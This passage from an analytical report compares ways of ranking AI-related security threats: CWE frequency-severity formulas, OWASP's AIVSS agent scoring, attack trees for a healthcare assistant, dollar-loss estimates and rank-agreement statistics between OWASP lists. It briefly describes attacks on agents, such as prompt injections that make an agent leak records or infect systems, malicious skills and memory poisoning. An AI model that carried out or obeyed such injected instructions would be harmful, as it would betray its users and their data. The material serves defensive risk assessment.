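Suppose that the rarest class has one record, the most common has 1,001, and average severities range from 4 to 9. Class A has 501 records with an average severity of 6, so it scores 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. Class B has 101 records with an average severity of 9, so it scores 0.1 × 1 × 100 = 10 and ranks below Class A, which is less severe but more common.

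*Measurements of the Most Significant* (2021) objects to an earlier version of the equation because frequencies and severities have very different distributions. It proposes a revised equation that compresses the frequencies by applying a logarithm twice. In the example, even a single logarithm would change the frequency values to about 0.90 and 0.67, and class B would rank first, 67 to 36. The order therefore depends on a judgement about whether a class with five times as many flaws should count five times as much.

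When severity is rescaled to the range found among the classes, adding one class can reverse the order of two others. Suppose each class's score is its frequency value times its rescaled severity, times 100. Class X has a frequency value of 0.5 and an average severity of 5, and class Y has 0.3 and 6. If average severities run from 4 to 9, Y leads by 12 to 10. Adding an unrelated class with an average severity of 2 extends the range to 2 to 9, and X then leads by 21 to 17, although the frequencies and average severities of X and Y are unchanged.

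Labelling the records also takes judgement. MITRE asked 281 organisations that publish CVE records to check 9,468 records with doubtful classes, and got answers on 2,459. In 2025 it also stopped merging narrow classes into broader ones. MITRE gives the example of CWE-269, improper privilege management, which had 219 records that year but would have had 633 with all its narrower classes included.

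The main list counts flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* applies the same formula to only the 182 records that also appear in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The resulting list reflects real attacks more closely, but it is based on so little data that the class in 11th place had only four records. Beyond tenth place, one record more or less could change the order, so MITRE published only ten entries.

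MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a method for choosing the most important attack techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods used mainly against ordinary computer systems. The method combines how often people report a technique, whether many attacks depend on it, and how much defenders can do about it with known safeguards. A damaging technique that nobody knows how to stop can therefore rank low. The ranking is reasonable for deciding what to work on next, but it would be misleading as a ranking of harm.

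### OWASP's score for agents

The ATT&CK method is a form of multi-criteria weighting, in which an analyst scores each item on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. OWASP's 75/25 split between votes and incidents is another example. AIVSS applies multi-criteria weighting to agents, using ten equally weighted criteria. Its latest version, 0.8, appeared on 19 March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026).

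AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP gives each of ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | Scores 1 when the agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without a person's approval |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Plans and uses tools on the basis of ordinary language |
| Context | Makes decisions from many signals in its surroundings |
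| Non-determinism | Behaves variably, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | Keeps memory between sessions |
| Identity | Can take on different roles or permissions as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works in a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The calculation has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

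AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

OWASP has applied this method to ten core risks, using one scenario for each. All ten calculations assume a working demonstration and no effective defences.

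| Risk | CVSS score | Sum of factors | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Supply chain and dependency risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Insecure critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
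| Memory and context manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

OWASP's contributors wrote the scenarios and then judged the CVSS metrics and the ten factors for each, so none of these inputs is a measurement. In the tool misuse scenario, an attacker gives an agent malicious instructions that make it infect internal systems, while in the goal manipulation scenario, an attacker gradually persuades an assistant without tools to give inaccurate answers. The first scenario could just as well serve as an example of goal manipulation. Goal manipulation would then score 9.8 if the sum of factors stayed at 6.5.

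Its CVSS score of 2.1 is also doubtful. OWASP rated user interaction as "active" because the attacker has to talk to the agent, but in CVSS this metric covers only interaction by someone other than the attacker. Correcting it would raise the score. A CVSS score of 6, for instance, would give an AIVSS score of 8.5.

OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025. They ranked access control violation first, closely followed by insecure critical systems interaction and goal manipulation. The risk that scored lowest in the worked examples ranked near the top in the survey. The average ratings of the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the scale. OWASP interprets this narrow spread as a sign that the risks are closely connected, but disagreement among contributors could also produce it. If half the contributors rate one risk 10 and another 1, and the other half do the opposite, both risks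 average 5.5.

AIVSS scores depend very little on how often attacks happen. If attackers began using goal manipulation every day, its score in the table would rise only from 7.1 to 7.2. OWASP sets the multiplier for a demonstrated attack close to the one for active attacks because many attacks on agents consist of ordinary language, which anyone can copy. However, searches of public web pages have found few serious attempts despite years of published demonstrations.

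The mitigation factor is similarly coarse. A strong defence multiplies a score by 0.67 whether it stops 80% of attacks or 99.9%. Partial defences cap the score at 8.3, so a flaw that has them can never be rated Critical, which starts at 9. OWASP says the 0.67 is provisional and that it will adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

Researchers can estimate weights from data instead of choosing them by hand. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats to machine-learning systems: 26 from MITRE ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They trained a neural network to estimate severity from features of code, models and threat reports, and they report checking it against known flaws and the costs of incidents. Such a model can avoid arbitrary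 weights, but its estimates still depend on which events became public and who estimated their costs.

### Attack trees and graphs

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and works back through the steps that could achieve it. Some steps are alternatives, while others must all succeed, sometimes in a fixed order. An attack graph does the same for a system in which many attack routes share steps. Both methods suit agents because an attack on an agent often passes through several components.

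*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) presents attack trees for a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and retrieves medical records. The trees cover three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and blocking access to the service. In a simplified tree for leaking records, the attacker first gains control of the model's input, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then injects a prompt.

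Invented probabilities show how such a tree works. If the first route is open 10% of the time and the second 5%, and the two are independent, at least one is open 14.5% of the time. If injection then succeeds 20% of the time, the attacker reaches the goal in 2.9% of cases. Blocking all interception, the second route, would lower this to 2%. Halving injection's success rate would lower it further, to 1.45%, because both routes depend on injection.

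Nagaraja and Bahsi used CVSS 3.1 exploitability scores instead of probabilities. They took the scores from CVE records of comparable flaws and made explicit assumptions for language-model attacks that had no CVE. They found that conventional attacks, attacks on the model and prompt injections often converged on a few dominant paths with shared choke points, where a defence could make several attacks harder.

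Most of these inputs are judgements. A CVE record is evidence that a flaw existed in some product, but an assessor assigns its exploitability score, and applying that score to the healthcare assistant requires another judgement. The finding about choke points is more reliable than the scores because it depends largely on how the components connect. However, it applies to one representative design, and a hospital whose components connect differently would need a different tree.

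In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used attack graphs to analyse two multi-agent applications, a trip planner and an email responder. Their software takes a list of facts about an application, such as which agents exchange messages and which tools they can use, and applies rules to find what an attacker could reach. They also built a database that records attacks with the model version, tools involved, success rate and severity. The graphs showed multi-step routes to stealing data and misleading users, and the team tried these routes on test versions of the applications.

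The success rates in this database are closer to measurements than Nagaraja and Bahsi's scores because they are based on published tests of named models. But the rates can be out of date for newer models, and a graph that proves an attack route exists doesn't show how often attackers will use it.

### Two threats in money

Open FAIR, like the expected-loss equation, estimates a specific organisation's expected loss in money. This makes its assumptions easier to question than those behind a score such as 9.7.

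Suppose a company's agents face 1,000 prompt injections a year, and its staff also install two malicious skills.

Injection: 1,000 attempts × 1% × $50,000 = $500,000

Malicious skill: 2 installations × 50% × $300,000 = $300,000

Injection ranks first. A sensitivity analysis asks how far each number would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse the order.

| Number | Estimate | Order reverses if it is |
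|---|---|---|
| Injection attempts | 1,000 | Below 600 |
| Injection success | 1% | Below 0.6% |
| Loss per injection | $50,000 | Below $30,000 |
| Malicious skills installed | 2 | Above 3.3 |
| Success of a malicious skill | 50% | Above 83% |
| Loss per malicious skill | $300,000 | Above $500,000 |

The company should check the injection success rate first. Published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 0.5% to 4.7% depending on the attacks, so a credible source could support either order. The number of malicious skills is at least as uncertain. Four malicious skills in a year would put that threat first, and a company that expects two could easily have four.

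Another company has the same exposure to injection but doesn't allow outside skills. Its expected loss from malicious skills is zero, so injection ranks first however rarely it succeeds. It still can't rule out supply-chain attacks, because it has other suppliers, such as those of its model and code libraries. A third company might install many skills for an agent that reads nothing from outside, and could reasonably put malicious skills first, but a published list gives all three companies the same order.

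The dollar figure for the loss per successful attack is still usually a guess by people who know the business rather than a measurement.

### Errors in the arithmetic

Many scoring methods multiply or add ordinal values, which show the order of levels but not the distance between them. A common method rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Suppose the likelihood levels stand for 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% a year, and the impact levels for $1,000, $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. A threat with likelihood 4 and impact 3 scores 12, and its expected annual loss is $20,000. A threat with likelihood 2 and impact 5 scores only 10, but its expected annual loss is $100,000.

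OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal and tells users not to average them, but the AIVSS formula adds ordinal values. An agent with six factors at "partial" gets 3 points, and one with two at "full" and one at "partial" gets 2.5. If "partial" were worth 0.2 instead of 0.5, the totals would be 1.2 and 2.2, and the second agent would rank higher. Either value is consistent with the labels "none", "partial" and "full". The CWE Top 25 has a related problem, since it averages CVSS scores.

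A decision tree can avoid this arithmetic. OWASP is working on one to accompany AIVSS, and a draft, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, has four possible outcomes: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. Someone still has to decide which answers lead to which outcome, but readers can see and dispute those decisions more easily than ones built into a multiplication formula.

Attack chains that share a step lead to double counting. Suppose two routes to a database both need the same stolen password, which an attacker has a 10% chance of getting. Each route then has a separate 50% chance of success, so each succeeds 5% of the time overall. An analyst who treats the routes as independent would calculate a 9.75% chance that at least one works. The correct figure is 7.5%, because both routes fail without the password. This error matters more in systems with more shared steps.

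AIVSS can also count one feature twice. When assessors rate harm to connected systems in CVSS, OWASP tells them to include every system that a compromised agent could reach through its tools and other agents. The factors for tools and multi-agent work then raise the score again for the same reach. In the CWE data, one organisation often gave a record both a specific class and the broader class that contains it. MITRE removed the broader labels because they considerably affected the ranking.

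The $800,000 total in the worked example would also be too high if a malicious skill worked by injecting instructions and the company counted the loss in both rows.

False precision is the easiest fault to recognise in threat scores. OWASP advises users to treat scores within the same severity band as equal, which reduces its ten worked examples to seven Critical risks and three High ones. But the boundaries between bands are no more exact than the scores' decimal places. Memory manipulation is rated High at 8.9, and raising one of its ten factors from 0 to 0.5 would make it Critical at 9.1. A team following OWASP's advice would also treat 7.0 and 8.9 as equal but act on the difference between 8.9 and 9.0.

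### Ranges and the benefit of a control

Using ranges instead of single estimates shows how uncertain a ranking is. Suppose the company thinks the injection success rate is equally likely to be 0.4%, 1% or 1.6%, and that it is equally likely to install one, two or three malicious skills a year. The expected loss from injection is then $200,000, $500,000 or $800,000, and the loss from malicious skills is $150,000, $300,000 or $450,000. If the two are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations, and the loss from injection is larger in seven of them. The company can report that injection has a 78% chance of ranking first, which is more informative than reporting only that it ranks first.

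This figure depends on the two estimates being independent. If careless staff make both problems worse, so that low values occur together and so do high values, injection always ranks first. If the high value of one occurs with the low value of the other, injection ranks first in two cases out of three. Analysts who use FAIR often simulate thousands of such combinations, but the extra runs don't correct a wrong assumption about how the inputs are related.

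A wide range may not matter if the company's actual decision is which control to buy. The benefit of a control is the loss it prevents minus its cost. Suppose the company is considering three controls. Limits on the agents' permissions would reduce the loss from every successful attack by 40%, a review of new skills would stop 80% of malicious ones, and a filter would stop 30% of the injections that now succeed.

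| Control | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Benefit alone | Benefit after permission limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | $70,000 | $320,000 | $250,000 | — |
| Skill review | $20,000 | $240,000 | $220,000 | $124,000 |
| Injection filter | $60,000 | $150,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |

Permission limits come first even though they aren't aimed at either threat in particular, so a company that ranks threats could easily miss their value. The separate benefits of the three controls add up to $560,000 a year, but all three together are worth $404,000, because once the limits are in place, each attack does less damage and the other two controls have less to prevent.

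The company can be fairly confident that injection costs it more than skills do. It can be even more confident that it should spend on the skill review first, because the review has a larger benefit than the filter in eight of the same nine combinations.

Nagaraja and Bahsi compare controls in a similar way. They represent each control as a change to the CVSS metrics of a step in the tree, assign it a simple cost level and calculate how much harder the attack path becomes. They compare three plans: securing the steps that come before an attack, adding guardrails around the model, and doing both. The method is useful early in a design, before anyone has data on losses. But CVSS has only a few levels for each metric. In version 3.1, raising an attack's complexity from low to high always reduces exploitability by 43%, so a guardrail represented this way has the same effect on the score whether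 it stops a tenth of attacks or nearly all of them.

The hardest number to obtain is how much a control reduces successful attacks because, as Truong-Le and colleagues found, published safeguards often haven't been tested against the attack in question. The company can use sensitivity analysis here too. The injection filter pays for itself if it stops at least 12% of the injections that would otherwise succeed, and the skill review needs to stop only about 7% of malicious skills to break even. A small trial could show whether each control reaches its break-even rate, even if it couldn't show whether the filter stops 25% or 35%.

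## How far two rankings agree

A security team's ranking of threats by its own loss estimates may differ in order from OWASP's published list. To measure the difference, the team first has to match the entries that refer to the same threat. A table of these matches is called a crosswalk.

### Matching the classes

OWASP includes a crosswalk in its 2026 LLM list. The 2025 edition had links to other frameworks inside each entry. According to Invicti, a single appendix now maps all ten risks to nine frameworks:

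- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion document on generative AI
- OWASP's Agentic list, its data-security list and AIVSS, its scoring system for agents
- the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix of AI controls

The appendix lists the version of each framework it uses, so a later revision doesn't change what a match means. Most of the nine frameworks don't rank threats by importance, so the appendix is more useful for finding controls than for comparing rankings.

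OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is larger and maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks. Some of the 51 may overlap, since the LLM and Agentic lists both have a supply-chain entry.

Many entries don't match one to one, even between editions of the same list. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tests for AI agents, traces the entries back to 2023. Since then, OWASP has merged model theft into unbounded consumption and split insecure plugin design between excessive agency and supply chain. A team with old records of model theft can relabel them, but has to reread each plugin record to decide where it belongs. Converting unbounded consumption records back to the old categories is harder, because the label doesn't show which incidents were thefts. A mapping may therefore work in only one direction, though OWASP describes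 its mapping between the Agentic list and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, as bidirectional.

The entry numbers cause further mistakes. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. Dehghantanha cites unbounded consumption as "LLM10" without a year, which is correct for the 2025 list, but LLM10 is improper output handling in 2026. Only LLM01, prompt injection, has kept its number and name in all three editions, but the 2026 entry also covers instructions hidden in images and audio. If a team linked a text filter to LLM01 in 2025, the link would still look valid, although the filter can't read an image.

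### What coverage percentages measure

A crosswalk also shows how much of one scheme has a match in another. Kumar and colleagues mapped their registry of agent incidents to the Agentic list and found that 451 of 487 records were within its scope. The other 36 were mainly perception and planning failures in systems that don't use generative AI, such as robots.

*SingGuard-NSFA*, by Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese technology company Ant Group, presents a guardrail, a program that checks what users send to an agent and what the agent replies. The researchers compared their taxonomy of threats with three OWASP schemes.

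| Mapping | Matched | Share | Without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident registry to Agentic list | 451 of 487 records | 93% | Mostly failures of non-generative systems |
| Guardrail to LLM list (2025) | 8 of 10 entries | 80% | Supply chain, misinformation |
| Guardrail to *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* | 8 of 17 threats | 47% | Nine threats, including poisoned communication between agents |
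| Guardrail to Agentic list | 6 of 10 entries | 60% | Supply chain, inter-agent communication, cascading failures, rogue agents |

The same guardrail covers 80%, 60% or 47% of the threats, depending on the scheme. Li and colleagues explain that the guardrail examines one message at a time, so they left out threats that are visible only across several messages or agents. The scheme with 17 entries includes more of these threats.

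These percentages also give every entry equal weight. The imaginary company described earlier expected to lose $10,000 a year to indirect prompt injection, $6,000 to memory poisoning and $40,000 to supply-chain compromise. The guardrail's taxonomy covers the first two, which make up 67% of the classes but only 29% of the expected losses. Li and colleagues also judged the matches themselves, and the guardrail may still miss a threat that their taxonomy includes.

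The registry's 93% figure doesn't show how much a ranking depends on the way the compiler counts labels. Of the 451 records in scope, 350 have more than one Agentic label. Suppose 40 records have goal hijack as their main label and tool misuse as a second one, while another 35 have only tool misuse. Goal hijack leads by 40 to 35 if only main labels count, but tool misuse leads by 75 to 40 if every label counts. Kumar and colleagues record which label is the main one, so either count is possible.

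### Three measures of agreement

Once the classes match, Kendall's tau measures how often two rankings agree about which of two entries comes first:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 when half the pairs are in reversed order.

Spearman's rho uses the distance that each entry moves. For n entries without ties, the formula is

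rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Rho also runs from −1 to 1, but it uses the square of each entry's change in rank, so one entry moving five places lowers it more than five entries moving one place each.

Unlike these two measures, average overlap gives extra weight to the top of a list, where a team with little time will probably start. It takes the share of entries that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, and so on down the list, and averages these shares. If two lists of ten differ only in that their first two entries are swapped, average overlap is 0.90, compared with 0.99 if only the last two are swapped. Tau is 0.96 in both cases. But average overlap has a less convenient scale, because two random orders of the same ten entries score 0.55 on average.

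### The LLM list from one edition to the next

If hidden context exposure counts as the same class as system prompt leakage, as Real Python treats it, there are 45 pairs to compare between the 2025 and 2026 lists. Twelve of these are reversed:

- Excessive agency overtook supply chain, poisoning and output handling.
- Unbounded consumption overtook misinformation, hidden context, embeddings and output handling.
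- Misinformation overtook hidden context, embeddings and output handling.
- Hidden context and embeddings each overtook output handling.

Tau is therefore (33 − 12) ÷ 45, or about 0.47. The squared changes in rank add up to 58, so rho is 1 − 348 ÷ 990, or about 0.65. Output handling alone accounts for five of the 12 reversals and contributes 25 to the total of 58. Average overlap is 0.84, because the first two entries stayed the same. Leaving out the renamed entry raises tau only to 0.50.

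Eight classes also appear in the 2023 list, if renamed entries again count as the same.

| Editions compared | Reversed pairs among the eight classes | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2025 | 10 of 28 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 2025 and 2026 | 6 of 28 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 2023 and 2026 | 14 of 28 | 0 | 0.07 |

The order changed more between the first two editions, when OWASP relied only on votes, than when OWASP added incident data. After both revisions, the order of these eight classes has almost nothing in common with the original, although prompt injection is still first.

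These figures measure changes in the list, and the danger itself could have changed much more or much less. If the loss from every threat doubled, the order would stay the same and tau would be 1. If three threats cost $101, $100 and $99 one year and $99, $100 and $101 the next, tau would be −1 even though no loss had changed by more than $2. OWASP also changed its method and several definitions in 2026, and either could have reordered the list without any change in what attackers do.

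### When an order is not resolved

Some reversals are also just chance. Suppose a database has 100 incidents in one class and 90 in another. If incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate, yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far counts typically fall from the average, is the square root of the average. For the difference between two independent counts, the standard deviation is the square root of their sum:

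√(100 + 90) ≈ 14

The gap of 10 is smaller than this, so the data don't settle which class is more common. Even if the true averages were exactly 100 and 90, the second class would have more incidents in over a fifth of years. Lists from two different years would rank the classes in opposite orders about a third of the time, even with no change in the threat.

A common standard is to treat a gap between two counts as real only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference. A class with 100 incidents can then be distinguished from one with 74 or fewer. With more data, proportionally smaller gaps meet the standard. Counts of 1,000 and 900 differ by 100, and the standard deviation of that difference is about 44.

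*Agents of Chaos* reports eight classes of attack, ranging from 70 distinct attacks to 11. None of the seven gaps between neighbouring classes would meet this standard, even if each attack were an independent observation. The largest gap, between classes with 51 and 34 attacks, is 1.8 standard deviations. The data do separate the first class from the fourth, so they support a rough division into common and uncommon classes but not the exact order.

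Real records are rarely independent. The Agent Incident Registry, for example, relies on a few prolific publishers. If incidents come in batches of five, the 100 incidents are 20 batches and the 90 are 18, and the standard deviation of the difference rises from 14 to about 31.

Shared labels, by contrast, reduce the uncertainty in the gap between two counts, so a compiler who ignores the overlap would overstate it. If 60 incidents belong to both classes, they add equally to both counts and can't affect the gap. The standard deviation of the gap then depends only on the 40 and 30 incidents that belong to one class each, and is √70, or about 8. The gap of 10 is still too small to resolve the order.

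None of these calculations accounts for labelling errors. If a classifier regularly labels prompt injections as disclosure, collecting more records will make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

A ranking can show its uncertainty by giving each class a range of ranks. With counts of 100, 90, 85 and 40, the first three classes could each be ranked "1 to 3", and the last would be fourth. Testing every pair in a list of ten can also produce false differences. If all ten threats were equally common, about two of the 45 pairs would still appear different by chance at the usual 95% level.

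### Comparing the LLM and Agentic lists

The table below matches entries in OWASP's two lists using their definitions and the rules Kumar and colleagues used to apply the Agentic labels. For instance, their rule for human-agent trust exploitation requires a person to rely on deceptive or incorrect output and then act on it, which is close to the LLM list's misinformation entry. Another analyst could defend different matches.

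| LLM list (2026) | Nearest entries on the Agentic list | Are the ranks comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | 1. Agent goal hijack | Roughly |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | None | No |
| 3. Excessive agency | 2. Tool misuse; 3. Identity and privilege abuse; 10. Rogue agents | Depends on the match |
| 4. Supply chain | 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Yes |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities; 6. Memory and context poisoning | Depends on the match |
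| 6. Unbounded consumption | None | No |
| 7. Misinformation | 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | Roughly |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | None | No |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | 6. Memory and context poisoning, in part | Depends on the match |
| 10. Improper output handling | 5. Unexpected code execution | Roughly |

Four entries in the LLM list each have one reasonably close match in the Agentic list, which gives six pairs to compare. Five pairs are in the same order in both lists. In the sixth, the LLM list ranks misinformation above output handling. The Agentic list reverses that order, ranking unexpected code execution (the match for output handling) above trust exploitation (the match for misinformation). Kendall's tau is 0.67, but with only four entries, a random order would agree at least this well one time in six.

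The other 39 pairs on the LLM list can't be compared directly. Of these, 24 involve disclosure, unbounded consumption or hidden context, which have no equivalent on the Agentic list. Invicti reports that the unbounded consumption entry refers readers to the Agentic list, but none of that list's ten entries is mainly about running up costs. Comparing the remaining 15 pairs depends on how an analyst matches excessive agency, data poisoning and embedding weaknesses to Agentic entries. The Agentic entries for insecure inter-agent communication and cascading failures have no close equivalent on the LLM list.

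The choice of matches can change tau considerably. Adding excessive agency to the four matched entries raises tau to 0.8 if it is matched with tool misuse, but lowers it to 0.2 if it is matched with rogue agents. Both matches are defensible because excessive agency covers an agent that misuses a tool as well as one that deletes a database on its own initiative.

Agreement between the two lists would be weak evidence that either order is right, because OWASP publishes both and they may reflect the opinions of similar experts.

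AIVSS gives scores instead of a numbered list, and five of its ten core risks clearly match risks on the Agentic list: tool misuse, supply chain, cascading failures, memory manipulation and goal manipulation. The scores in OWASP's worked examples put five of the ten pairs of these risks in the opposite order from the Agentic list, so tau is 0. Four of those five reversals involve goal manipulation, which is first on the Agentic list but has the lowest score. Scoring it on the tool misuse scenario would give it 9.8 and raise tau to 0.6.
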